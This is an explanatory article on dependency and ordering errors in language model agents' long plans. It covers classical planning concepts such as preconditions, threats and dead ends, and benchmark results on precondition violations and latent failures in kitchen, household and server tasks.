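# Dependency and Ordering Errors in Long Plans Made by Language Model Agents

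## What it means for one step of a plan to depend on another

A language model agent is a program that gives a task to a language model and lets the model work on it through repeated actions, such as running a command, editing a file, calling a web service or moving a robot's arm. A task can take dozens or hundreds of steps, and many steps depend on earlier ones. A program cannot read a file that does not exist yet, and a cook who has just sliced raw chicken has to wash the board before chopping lettuce on it. An agent makes a dependency or ordering error when it gets a relation like these wrong. It may act too early and get an error message, choose an order in which every step runs but the result is spoiled, or use up something that a later step needs.

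Most of the vocabulary for these errors comes from automated planning, a branch of AI research that developed around work on robots in the early 1970s. Current research on language model agents still uses these terms, often with the original notation.

### The agent loop

Language model agents work in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one in Codex, OpenAI's agent for software work. The program sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

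The prompt is also the agent's working memory, and it has a maximum length. When it grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list that represents the conversation so far. Claude Code, a similar agent from Anthropic, does much the same, and detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. This is a problem for dependencies because step 180 may rely on a fact that entered the conversation at step 5.

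A model can also write out a whole plan before taking any action. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) distinguishes offline planners from online agents by the information they receive. An offline planner receives a description of the task and returns either a complete plan or a declaration that no plan exists. It can reason for any length of time, but it gets no further information from its environment. An online agent takes an action, sees the result and then chooses the next one. Some of its actions only gather information, such as listing files or measuring free disk space, while others change the environment.

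The agents in that study did worse online than offline, and they changed their surroundings far more often than they inspected them. In principle the online agent has the easier job, because given enough steps it can read the task, write the same plan an offline planner would have written, and carry it out. Commercial agents mix online and offline planning. Codex gives the model a tool for updating a written plan as it works, and Claude Code has a mode in which the agent explores and proposes a plan without editing the source files.

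### A database that has to change format

Suppose an agent manages a server whose 500 GB disk holds a 200 GB database and has 300 GB free. The agent has to convert the database to a new format and then free the space used by the old copy. The conversion program writes a second 200 GB copy on the same disk. It also marks records in the original as it moves them, so a crash halfway through can leave neither copy usable.

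A cautious agent would start with a backup. If it writes the backup to the same disk, only 100 GB remains free and the conversion cannot start. Deleting the backup would let the conversion run, but would leave nothing to restore from if the conversion failed. A plan with five steps works: copy the database to another machine, test that this backup restores, convert the database, check the converted version, and only then delete the old copy.

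### States, actions and valid plans

Classical planning describes a task with five parts, which Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues write as (S, A, γ, s₀, G). S is the set of possible states, where a state is everything relevant to the task that is true of the agent's surroundings at one moment. A is the set of actions. The transition function γ gives the state that results from taking an action in a given state, and is undefined when the action is impossible in that state. The task starts in s₀, and G is the set of states that count as success. A plan is a sequence of actions. It is executable if each action is possible in the state that the earlier actions produce, and valid if it is executable and ends in a state in G.

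Nobody could write out γ state by state for a real server. In *STRIPS*, Fikes and Nilsson (1971) introduced the shortcut that planners have used ever since. Their problem solver, part of a robot project at the Stanford Research Institute, described each action with three items. The precondition states what must be true for the action to be possible. The add list names the facts the action makes true, and the delete list names those that may stop being true. To push a box from one place to another, for example, the robot and the box must both be at the first place. The action deletes those two facts and adds that both are at the second. Any fact on neither list stays unchanged.

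*The FF Planning System* (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2011) defines an action o as the triple (pre(o), add(o), del(o)) and a state S as a set of facts. If pre(o) ⊆ S, taking the action gives the new state (S ∪ add(o)) ∖ del(o). Otherwise, the result is undefined. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (October 2026), an agent planner, updates states in nearly the same way, but removes facts before adding them. The order matters only when an action has the same fact on both its add and delete lists. For example, if overwriting a file both deletes and adds the fact that the file exists, the file exists afterwards under the newer rule but not under the older one.

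Here is the database task in this form. The fact "space" means that at least 200 GB is free on the server.

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back up locally | database intact, space | local backup | space |
| Delete local backup | local backup | space | local backup |
| Back up to another machine | database intact | remote backup | nothing |
| Test remote backup | remote backup | tested backup | nothing |
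| Convert | database intact, space | converted copy | space |
| Check converted copy | converted copy | checked copy | nothing |
| Delete old copy | old copy | space | old copy, database intact |

At the start, the database is intact, the old copy exists and there is space. The goal is to have a converted copy and space. Under these rules, the shortest valid plan has two steps: convert the database, then delete the old copy. A planner that searches for the shortest plan, like the breadth-first search in *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning*, would return this plan. No competent administrator would accept it, because it doesn't include a backup. But γ gives every action a single outcome, so in this model the conversion never fails and a backup is unnecessary.

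One fix is to add the safety checks to the preconditions. "Convert" then also requires a tested backup, and "delete old copy" also requires a checked copy. This makes the two-step plan invalid and the five-step plan the shortest valid one. Any program that checks plans mechanically is therefore only as reliable as the rules it uses.

### Open conditions and threats

Partial-order planners record why steps must come in a certain order, which an ordered list of steps does not show. They keep a set of actions and order two of them only when something requires it. McAllester and Rosenblatt, in *Systematic Nonlinear Planning*, gave a simple algorithm of this sort, based on Tate's earlier planner NONLIN. The algorithm's descendants use causal links, each of which records that one action supplies a particular fact and that a later action relies on it.

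*Basic POCL Planning Algorithm* (Younes, 2003) describes two kinds of flaw that an unfinished plan can have. An open condition is a precondition "that we haven't decided how to establish" (Nau, *Lecture slides for Automated Planning*), meaning that the planner has not yet linked it to an action that would make it true. A threat is an action that could fall between the two actions joined by a causal link and make the linked fact false. The planner closes an open condition by linking it to an action already in the plan or to a new one. It removes a threat by moving the threatening action before the action that supplies the fact or after the action that needs it.

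The server example illustrates both flaws. If the plan contains "convert" but no backup, the tested backup is an open condition. The local backup is a threat because it uses up space that was available from the start and that conversion needs. The result is an undone prerequisite, a condition that was met until another step undid it before the step that needed it.

Reordering the steps does not help here. The backup cannot come before the start, and a backup made after the conversion would be too late to protect it (only 100 GB would be free by then anyway). Deleting the local backup before the conversion would restore the space but remove the protection, which is a second threat, to the link between the backup and the conversion. The agent has to replace the local backup with one on another machine, which resolves the conflict because it uses none of the disk space the conversion needs.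 An agent that tries to fix every ordering problem by reordering its steps will not find this plan.

### Refused steps, silent errors and lock-outs

The simplest error is a precondition violation, an attempt to take an action whose preconditions do not hold. For example, the agent makes its local backup and starts the conversion with only 100 GB free, and the conversion program stops with a message about disk space. The message is useful because it appears immediately and concerns the right step. The damage is usually small.

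A latent failure produces no error message when it occurs and becomes apparent only later, if at all. Suppose the backup command finishes normally but writes an unreadable file, and the agent skips the test. The agent can still run every later step, and nobody finds out that the backup is unreadable unless the conversion crashes and they need to restore from it. Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) took the term for *SIMMER*, their test of cooking plans, from safety engineering, where it means an error that lies dormant until other factors combine with it. In their main example, the agent slices raw chicken on a cutting board, cooks it, and prepares salad on the same board without washing it. Each action is possible when the agent takes it, but bacteria from the chicken get into the salad.

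Whether an error is latent depends partly on which preconditions the rules include. If someone adds "the board is clean" to the preconditions for chopping vegetables, the same plan stops at the third step with an ordinary precondition violation, whereas before the error would have gone unnoticed at that step.

The third error, a lock-out, is a dead end or a blockage that the agent itself caused by using up, destroying or closing off something it needed. Hoffmann and Nebel call a state a dead end if the agent can reach it and no sequence of actions leads from it to the goal. *Learning General Policies From Examples* (2025) uses the same definition and calls a reachable state "alive" if it is neither a goal nor a dead end. The full disk is a mild lock-out, since the agent can still delete the backup. The state is still alive after the agent deletes the backup, because the conversion may succeed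 and there is still time to copy the database elsewhere. It becomes a dead end if the agent converts without a backup and the conversion crashes. Deleting the backup made that dead end possible, although it looked like a sensible way to free some space.

These errors can overlap. Lu and colleagues treat irreversible failures as a subset of latent ones. They contrast vegetables cut on an unwashed board, which no later step can clean, with a soup that only lacks salt. But an irreversible failure can also be apparent right away. An agent that removes its own access to a server finds out when its next command is refused, and by then it cannot get back in.

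Avoiding tasks that contain dead ends requires identifying them, which can be hard. Hoffmann and Nebel proved that deciding whether a task is free of dead ends is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Easier tests settle some tasks. *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011) explains that if every action can be exactly undone by another, the agent can always go back the way it came, so a solvable task has no dead ends. Several standard puzzles in planning research have this property, including stacking blocks and moving parcels by truck. Work on servers lacks it. For example, Anthropic notes that Claude Code snapshots a file before editing it and can restore it later, but cannot do this for actions that affect remote databases or deployments.

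### Kinds of dependency

STRIPS was built to handle physical dependencies. *GAVEL* (2026), a planning method for robots, sorts them into four groups: the robot must be near the object, the object must permit the action, the gripper must be holding the right thing or nothing, and any container around the object must be open. It also tracks duties that arise after a step. A robot that opens a container must close it again, and one that switches on a dangerous appliance must later switch it off. An agent can forget such a duty without blocking any later action.

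In office and software work, the usual dependency is on data, as when one tool needs a customer number that another returns. *ParaAgent* (2026) maps dependencies across a library of 50,011 tools. It distinguishes hard dependencies, where a tool requires a value or state that another produces, from soft ones, where the order is customary and may vary with the task. It classifies 43,087 of 147,503 directed relations, about 29%, as hard. Three language models voted on each candidate pair and a fourth broke ties, so the figures reflect models' judgments about the tools, not failures in use. An agent often has less information than such a map provides. *Contract2Tool* (2026) points out that the usual machine-readable description of a tool covers how to call it but omits much of what must be true beforehand or will be true afterwards.

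Permission works like a precondition that the agent often cannot satisfy alone. In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it edits files or runs shell commands, so a step may have to wait for a person. Bolin explains, however, that the Codex sandbox, which limits the files and networks a command can reach, covers only Codex's own shell tool, and that tools from other providers have to enforce their own limits. The fact that a command ran therefore doesn't prove that anyone authorised it.

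A fact can become false over time without any action by the agent. If customers keep writing to the database after the agent backs it up at noon, the backup is missing whatever they added by one o'clock. The fact "the backup matches the database" no longer holds because the database has changed. Fikes and Nilsson faced a similar problem with their robot. The statement that two boxes stand side by side follows from the positions of both, so STRIPS must drop it once either box moves. To make this possible, they stored with each derived fact the basic facts it depends on. Claude Code has a more modest mechanism, which adds a note to the conversation when a file that the agent read earlier has changed on disk.

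Dependencies created by shared quantities are harder to see because no single step contains the problem. *HyperMCTS* (2026) gives the example of a total budget, which depends on several decisions together, so a plan can meet most of its separate requirements and still be wrong. Such limits are awkward to express with facts that are only true or false, so planning languages also allow numbers. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues used numbers for a task in which a server may accept more work only while its load is below its capacity. On the 500 GB disk, the 300 GB of free space is enough for either the backup or the conversion alone, but together they need 400 GB. An agent that checks each step against the initial free space will approve both.

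## Acting before a prerequisite holds

Precondition violations are the easiest dependency errors to count. If every action has written rules, a program can check the agent's plan in order and stop at the first step whose preconditions do not hold. The position of that step in the plan is called the first-error depth.

In a small task from the study by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, two servers each handle one bucket of traffic, and a third bucket is waiting. The agent has to move all three buckets onto the first server and switch off the second, which can be switched off only when its load is zero. The shortest plan has four actions: take the bucket off the second server, assign it to the first, assign the waiting bucket to the first, and switch off the second. Eight of the 24 possible orders are valid, because the bucket has to come off the second server before it can be assigned to the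 first and before the second can be switched off. The waiting bucket can be assigned at any point. If the agent tries to switch off the second server first, the program stops there and reports a load of 1 where the rule requires 0.

The report does not show why the agent made the mistake. The agent may lack the rule that a server has to be empty before it is switched off, it may have the rule but have lost track of which server holds the bucket, or it may have a command that lists the current loads and not use it. A better description of the "switch off" action would help an agent that lacks the rule, but not one that never checks the loads. Experiments differ in which of these causes they leave open, and that matters more for interpreting their results than the headline error rates do.

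### Fifty tasks with hidden rules

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues wrote 50 tasks in five domains. Three domains have long been standard in planning research: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms with a two-gripper robot, and delivering packages by truck and aeroplane. The other two, server load and hospital beds, are new. Each domain has eight solvable tasks and two unsolvable ones. The shortest valid plans range from 2 to 63 actions.

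The model receives a prose description of the task, which covers the starting situation and the requirements and effects of every action. A validator checks each step against a formal version that the model does not receive. Since the prose description contains every rule the model needs, a violation usually means that the model misapplied a rule or lost track of the state.

The study covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which are older models not trained for long reasoning. The researchers chose them to test prompting methods that other groups had designed for such models. They ran each model once on every task with each of six prompting methods offline and three agent designs online, for 1,800 episodes in total.

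The best offline combination was GPT-4o with an instruction to think step by step before writing its plan, which solved 31 of the 40 solvable tasks (77.5%). Across the six prompting methods, between 46% and 64% of plans for solvable tasks contained an action that was impossible when its turn came, and such plans made up 89% of the failures. Only 2.5% to 9% of plans, depending on the method, ran to the end but missed the goal. Plans that worked were usually the shortest possible. The models mostly seem to have chosen a sensible route but missed a precondition along the way. Flash-Lite was an exception when given a plain request, as 45% of its plans ran to the end but only 25% reached the goal.

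Plan length explains less of this than one might expect. The models solved 30.2% of both the delivery tasks, which need up to 63 actions, and the block-stacking tasks, which need at most 14. The hospital tasks were the hardest offline, with 27.6% solved, although none needs more than 11 actions. A short plan with many side effects can be harder than a long one that repeats the same few moves. In the hospital tasks, for example, moving or discharging a patient leaves the bed dirty, and nobody can use it until the agent cleans it.

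Elaborate prompting did little to improve success. Tree of Thoughts, which has the model propose and score several continuations of a plan, used about 22 times as many tokens as a plain request and lowered the success rate for three of the four models. Thinking step by step raised GPT-4o's success rate from 57.5% to 77.5%, but even this gain was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The gain may well be real, since with 40 tasks the test could detect only differences of about 25 points or more.

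### Why acting step by step should not have hurt

In the online version, the agent has tools that return the task overview, the list of objects, the catalogue of actions and the current state. Another tool carries out one action and returns only an acknowledgement. An impossible action ends the episode because it could be unsafe or illegal in a real deployment. A typing mistake, such as the name of an object that does not exist, only produces an error message.

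The researchers proved that an online agent can always match an offline planner built on the same model, provided it has enough calls. The agent needs n + 5 calls to carry out an n-step plan, including four to collect the task description and one to declare itself finished. The budget for a solvable task is 20 calls or three times the length of the shortest plan, whichever is larger. The longest delivery task needs 68 calls and has a budget of 189. Every successful offline plan in the study fits within the budget for its task.

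All four models nevertheless did worse. The best online result was 40%, or 16 of 40 tasks, for GPT-4o with ReAct, a common design in which the model writes brief reasoning before each tool call. Precondition violations ended about two-thirds of all episodes on solvable tasks. The instructions warned agents that one invalid move would end the episode and told them to query the state when unsure, but they seldom queried it. Episodes averaged 5.8 actions and 0.5 state queries, and only 7.3% of actions followed a fresh query. In 58% of the episodes in which an agent acted at all, it never queried the state.

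Failure to observe the environment cannot explain the whole gap, because offline planners have nothing to observe and still did better. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think that online agents start acting before they have worked out the whole route to the goal, and that they seldom verify what they assume about the state. This is plausible, but the study did not include the obvious test, an agent that had to write out a full plan before its first action.

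Adding a critic, a second call to the same model that reviewed every proposed action and could reject it, did not help. Violations ended 66% of the critic's episodes on solvable tasks, against 67% for plain ReAct, and another 15% ran out of calls because each rejected proposal used one. The critic read the same history as the agent and had no tools, so it could not independently detect the agent's errors about where a block stood. Adding short written lessons after typing mistakes also did no better than ReAct.

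### When no order of steps will work

Sometimes the agent cannot meet a prerequisite at all. In one unsolvable task, the researchers removed the only truck in the package's destination city. In another, the robot's grippers are neither free nor holding a ball, so it can never pick one up. The correct response is to declare the task impossible, and the instructions explained how to do so.

The models correctly declared an unsolvable task impossible in 32 of 360 episodes (8.9%). More than half of the correct offline answers came from the single task with the useless grippers. The models wrongly declared a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 episodes. Online, in about nine in ten of the missed cases, the agent kept pursuing the unreachable goal until it violated a precondition.

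Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues cite a 2024 evaluation in which OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, did better but still recognised only 27% of unsolvable block-stacking tasks. For a working agent, failing to recognise unsolvable tasks matters as much as the violations themselves, because an agent that never concludes that a task can't be done will keep trying things.

### What reasoning models can do

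For several years, the standard evidence that language models could not plan came from PlanBench, a 2023 test by Valmeekam and colleagues built on classical planning tasks. Models wrote plausible plans that failed when a validator checked them, and more of these plans failed when the researchers disguised the names of actions and objects. The tasks were small; the block-stacking problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps.

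That evidence is now out of date. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including block-stacking problems with up to 477 blocks. They gave each language model the formal rules, the starting state, the goal, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common pitfalls. The models had no tools, and a validator checked every plan. For comparison, they also ran conventional planning programs, including two winners of the 2023 competition, and allowed them 30 minutes per task.

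| Model or planner | Tasks solved of 360, normal names | Tasks solved of 360, disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu (competition winner) | 234 | 234 |
| LAMA (older standard planner) | 204 | 204 |

GPT-4.1, which like GPT-4o was not trained for long reasoning, solved 20 tasks, and GPT-5 solved 205. So the violation rates for GPT-4o and the 2.0 Gemini models are a poor guide to how a reasoning model would do offline. GPT-5 produced the longest valid plan, which had 1,729 steps. A model with an independent 1-in-2,500 chance of an error at each step would complete a plan that long without an error only about half the time.

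To disguise a task, the researchers replaced every name with a random string. An action such as "drive" loses its recognizable name but keeps its preconditions and effects, so a conventional planner performs identically. A model that solves fewer tasks when they are disguised must have been helped somewhat by the ordinary meanings of the words. GPT-5 lost about a quarter of its solved tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 14 out of 245.

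In its reasoning, Gemini often identified the disguised domain from its structure, for example by likening moving things around a grid to the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. It did this in four of the eight domains, where memory of similar puzzles may have helped. But it lost only seven tasks in total across the other four, which it never identified, so recall of familiar puzzles cannot account for most of its performance.

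*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) also supports this conclusion. It tested Gemini 3 Pro on tasks whose underlying graph has long, separate arms that the planner must traverse. The model still solved these tasks at sizes where both the LAMA planner and a planner that guarantees shortest plans failed. Its use of reasoning tokens grew in proportion to the number of steps, as expected if it worked through the plan one step at a time. Its performance stayed high when the names were disguised.

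The models do worse than planners on some kinds of task. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 of the 45 planetary rover tasks, while LAMA solved 34. It solved 36 of the 45 elevator tasks, while all three planners solved every one. It also needs far more computing power than a planner that runs on a single processor core and often finishes in seconds.

These tests give the model complete and correct rules and a complete and correct starting state, and nothing changes except through the model's own actions, so it never has to discover a missing rule or look anything up. The scores are good evidence that reasoning models can keep track of a state over hundreds of steps, which older models could not do. However, they do not show whether the same models, working as agents, would check a server's load before switching it off. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning models may behave differently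 from the ones they tested.

### Steps that never make it into the plan

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Agent Interface*, tested 18 models in two household simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. When a plan failed to run, their software sorted the failure into one of four types. A missing step means the plan never established a precondition, as when the agent tries to take something out of a closed box. A wrong-order error means the steps are in the wrong sequence. An additional step repeats something already done, such as opening an open box. An affordance error is an attempt to use an object in a way it doesn't allow.

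The table gives results for BEHAVIOR, where the 100 tasks have an average of 14.6 steps.

| Model | Plan runs to the end | Missing step | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 42% | 38% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 36% | 9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54% | 39% | 6% |
| o1-mini | 65% | 17% | 7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69% | 25% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 91% | 6% | 0% |

For every model here, missing steps outnumber wrong-order errors, usually by a wide margin. Reordering can't repair a plan that lacks a necessary step, such as opening a box before taking an object out of it. The same models left out a step in 9% to 18% of the shorter VirtualHome tasks and got the order wrong in at most 2%. Many of the omissions involve conditions that people rarely mention, such as the need for a sitting character to stand up first.

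Li and colleagues also asked the models to write out the preconditions and effects of the actions, and scored the answers against rules written by experts. On BEHAVIOR, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview scored almost the same for their rules, at 67.9 and 69.5 out of 100. Yet Claude left out a necessary step in 25% of tasks, compared with only 6% for o1-preview. The reasoning model's advantage seems to come mostly from applying the rules while planning, and much less from stating them more accurately. This is one comparison between two models from 2024, but it fits the later jump in classical planning scores.

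The advantage did not carry over to VirtualHome, where o1-preview's plans ran to the end 72.5% of the time, against 81.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It missed slightly fewer steps than Claude. Its plans failed mainly because it named things that did not exist or wrote answers that the software couldn't read, so a low overall score does not necessarily mean that a model violated many preconditions.

### Prerequisites that take time

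Some prerequisites come true only after a delay. *Robotouille* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Leong and colleagues, 2025) simulates a kitchen in which meat has to cook, potatoes have to fry and water has to boil. Each of these actions starts a timer, h(x) = d − (x − i), where d is the delay, i is the step at which the timer started and x is the current step. The meat counts as cooked when h reaches zero. If it goes on the stove at step 4 with a delay of 3, it isn't ready for a burger at step 6 but is at step 7, even though the agent has done nothing more to it. A good plan uses the waiting time for other work, such as cutting the lettuce.

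The best agent, GPT-4o with ReAct, succeeded in 47% of the tasks without delays and 11% of the tasks with them. It had to finish within one and a half times the smallest possible number of steps, so a correct plan could fail if the agent waited needlessly. The tasks with delays also tend to be longer, which accounts for some of the difference, but the delayed versions were still harder when the researchers compared similar recipes.

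Each stove, fryer or cutting board holds one item, and the agent's most common violation was trying to use one that was already occupied. This mistake, which is not about timing, accounted for 24.5% of failures in tasks without delays and 53.4% in tasks with them. Recipes in the tasks with delays use more kinds of station, so the agent has more chances to make it.

The researchers then stated the kitchen's rules more fully for 30 of the tasks with delays. Failures from breaking the rule about stations fell from eight to four, so some of them had come from not knowing the rule. But failures from misreading the state rose from five to seven, mainly because the agent assumed that any meat on a stove was already cooked. Success rose from 30% to 40%, a difference too small to mean much with so few tasks. An agent that avoids one error will often make another later, and a better description of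 the rules does not help it read the state correctly.

Robotouille also seems to contradict the study with hidden rules, because in its kitchen, acting step by step worked much better than planning in advance. On the tasks without delays, GPT-4o solved 47% with ReAct but only 14% when it had to write the whole plan first, even with step-by-step reasoning. In the other study, the same model dropped from 77.5% offline to 40% online, also with ReAct.

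Two differences between the environments could explain the reversal. The kitchen returns the new state after every action, so the agent doesn't have to decide to look. An impossible action there also does nothing except waste a step, so the agent can try again. Nobody has varied these features separately, and the tasks differ too, so it isn't clear how much each contributes. Still, the agents in the other study seldom asked for the new state, which is a good reason to have tools return it with their results when this adds little overhead.

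Retrying helps less if the agent repeats its mistake. In the tasks without delays, GPT-4o seldom broke the rule about stations again after recovering from a violation. In the tasks with delays, its failed runs contained many more repeated states, which suggests that it was stuck in a loop.

### When the model has the rules wrong

In all these tests, the agent receives at least some description of what each action requires. Often, though, an agent has no such description and must rely on the model's own predictions of the requirements. Minecraft is convenient for studying this because its recipes are strict. For example, an iron nugget requires an iron ingot, and the only way to get an ingot is to smelt it. The recipes form a graph with no cycles, in which each link gives an item, the quantity needed and the item it helps to produce.

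Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Experience-Based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft*, asked a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to write this graph from memory. The model left out real requirements and included items that don't exist in the game. One wrong recipe can ruin every plan that depends on it, even if the agent orders its steps carefully and tracks its inventory. Telling the model that an attempt had failed did not reliably help, because it often repeated the wrong answer or replaced it with a different wrong one.

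Their agent, XENON, therefore keeps the dependency graph in a separate record and corrects it with ordinary program code instead of the model. When the agent obtains an item, the code replaces the assumed recipe with the ingredients the agent actually used up.

Failures are harder to learn from because they show only that an attempt did not work. The agent may have had the wrong ingredients, or it may have tried to craft something that it should have smelted. For each item, XENON counts the successes S and failures F of three actions (mine, craft and smelt). It rules an action out when F ≥ S + x₀, where x₀ allows for some failures due to chance. XENON treats the recipe as wrong only after ruling out all three actions. It then guesses a new one from the recipes of similarly named items that it has already obtained. If it still cannot obtain the item after many revisions, it treats the item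 as possibly nonexistent and removes it from the recipes of other items.

XENON with the 7-billion-parameter model did better on long Minecraft goals than earlier agents that used much larger models such as GPT-4. It also coped with changes to the game's rules, which make a model's memory of the real game a handicap.

The method only works where the agent is allowed to fail. If x₀ is 2, for instance, an agent that has never obtained an item has to fail at it six times before it starts to question the recipe. That is reasonable when a failed attempt wastes a few moments of play. An agent converting the only copy of a database cannot learn its preconditions this way, because a failed attempt could destroy the data.

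## Plans that run without an error but in a harmful order

A program that checks preconditions rejects only steps that are impossible when the agent takes them, and many harmful steps are possible. *PlanGuard* (Chen, Miao et al., 2026) gives the example of a robot that turns on a stove burner and then puts napkins down beside it. Either action would be harmless on its own. The lit burner doesn't prevent the robot from placing the napkins, so both steps succeed and the napkins may catch fire.

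### The chicken and the salad

In the raw chicken example from SIMMER, suppose the agent has one cutting board and has to serve cooked chicken with a salad. It must slice the chicken before cooking it, and it must finish everything before serving. The lettuce can be chopped at any point. If the agent never washes the board, that leaves three possible orders:

| Order of steps | Board when the lettuce touches it | Salad |
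|---|---|---|
| Chop lettuce, slice chicken, cook chicken | clean | safe |
| Slice chicken, chop lettuce, cook chicken | contaminated | contaminated |
| Slice chicken, cook chicken, chop lettuce | contaminated | contaminated |

All three plans contain the same actions, and a validator that checks only whether each action is possible accepts all of them. A partial-order planner with a rule that lettuce needs a clean board would treat slicing the chicken as a threat. The agent can remove the threat by chopping the lettuce first or by washing the board before the lettuce goes on it.

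Once the lettuce has touched the dirty board, washing the board protects only the next thing the agent puts on it. Cooking the lettuce would make it safe, but the result would no longer be a salad. The damage to that lettuce is irreversible, but the agent can throw it away and start again with a fresh one, so the task becomes a dead end only if there is no other lettuce.

Order matters in real kitchens too. The US Department of Agriculture advises people to prepare salads and other food they won't cook before handling raw meat. *Observational Study of the Impact of a Food Safety Intervention* found contaminated lettuce in 15% to 31% of the salads that home cooks made alongside chicken in a test kitchen. The rate varied with whether the cooks washed the chicken and whether they had received food safety advice.

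### How SIMMER detects silent errors

Lu and colleagues built their simulated kitchen from cooking instructions on wikiHow and Instructables. GPT-5.4 extracted the actions and objects and drafted most of the rules, which the researchers corrected. The kitchen has 77 actions and 262 objects. The 100 tasks range from custard yogurt toast to red velvet cupcakes and involve 26.6 actions on average. Each model receives the goal, the objects with their starting states, and the actions with their preconditions and effects. It then writes a complete plan. The standard prompt does not mention hygiene or tell the model to turn appliances off.

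The checker works in two phases. In the first, it checks preconditions step by step and records any violation as an immediate failure. It also tracks some facts that are not in any precondition. When raw meat or an unwashed vegetable touches a surface, the checker marks the surface as contaminated, and then the next food that touches it.

After the last step, the second phase checks the final state for latent failures. The published pseudocode flags food that is still contaminated, uncooked or unwashed, and appliances that are still on. The paper defines latent failures more broadly, giving the example of a cake without baking powder. None of the listed checks would catch that omission, so a plan that SIMMER counts as free of error could still produce a bad cake.

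The checker also continues after an immediate failure. If the agent tries to pick up an egg while holding a bowl, the checker records the violation and applies the action's effects anyway. A single plan can therefore have both kinds of failure, although a real agent might never have reached the later one.

### How often plans fail silently

The researchers tested six models in March 2026, with one plan per task. The first four columns of figures come from their main results. The last column is "any failure" minus "immediate failure", which is the number of plans with only latent failures.

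| Model | Any failure | Immediate failure | Latent failure | Irreversible failure | Latent only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87 | 74 | 56 | 24 | 13 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83 | 66 | 32 | 20 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89 | 85 | 29 | 28 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 99 | 52 | 45 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99 | 96 | 48 | 36 | 3 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99 | 99 | 46 | 34 | 0 |

No model produced more than 17% of its plans without error. Depending on the model, 29% to 56% of plans had a latent failure, and 20% to 45% had an irreversible one.

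Most of the plans with latent failures also contained an impossible step (last column). Plans that ran without an error but in a harmful order were much rarer, mainly because few plans ran without an error at all. Among plans with no impossible step, half of GPT-5.4's 26, half of Gemini 3 Flash's 34, and 4 of Claude Opus 4.6's 15 had a latent failure. These numbers are small, but they suggest that passing a precondition check is weak evidence that a plan is safe.

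Better feedback about impossible steps does not prevent harmful ordering. When GPT-5.4 worked step by step with the ReAct method and received the checker's response to each action, its immediate failures fell from 1.75 to 0.06 per plan, but its latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98. The responses contained no warning about contamination. The researchers think the extra steps the agent took to recover from errors also gave it more chances to create a hazard.

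Irreversible failures made up just under half of all latent failures for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, and between 84% and 97% for the other four models.

These results probably understate what the models can do. GPT-5.4 ran at low reasoning effort, and Llama and Qwen ran with reasoning switched off. Reasoning made a large difference in the classical planning tests, and prompting the stronger models to look for hazards also reduced latent failures here.

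### Three causes

Latent failures in SIMMER most often came from conditions that spread by contact. In one of GPT-5.4's plans, the agent picks up raw bacon at step 14, cooks it with an egg, and then picks up bread at step 46 without washing its hands. A second plan for the same dish handles the bread at step 6 and the bacon at step 27, so the bread stays clean without handwashing.

Other failures came from unstated prerequisites. Recipes rarely tell the cook to wash vegetables because most cooks know to, so a model that learned from recipes may leave the step out.

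In the remaining failures, the agent skipped final steps, such as turning off the oven or closing the refrigerator. The bacon plan also has this problem, since the agent leaves the stove on. The prompt may have contributed by requiring every plan to end with serving the dish, which meant the agent had to do any tidying up before serving.

Two people sorted the failures into these categories and agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.716 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). They disagreed mainly over whether a failure came from contact or from an unstated prerequisite, which can be hard to separate. In the bacon plan, for example, the bread is contaminated by contact, but only because the agent skipped a hand wash that no rule required.

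### Which failures are about order?

A useful test for an ordering error is whether the same steps would be safe in a different order. Handling the bread before the bacon prevents the contamination, so that failure is an ordering error, even though adding a hand wash would also have prevented it. Leaving a stove on or a vegetable unwashed is an omission, like the missing steps in the household simulators.

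Formal rules may not distinguish misordered steps from missing ones. *SENTINEL* (2025), a framework for checking household agents, expresses one rule as G(OvenOn → F[0,10] OvenOff), which means that whenever the oven is on, it must be off at some point within the next ten minutes. An agent that never turns the oven off breaks this rule about sequence, but its plan can only be fixed by adding a step. SIMMER does not report how many of its failures reordering alone would fix, so its latent failure rates are not rates of bad ordering.

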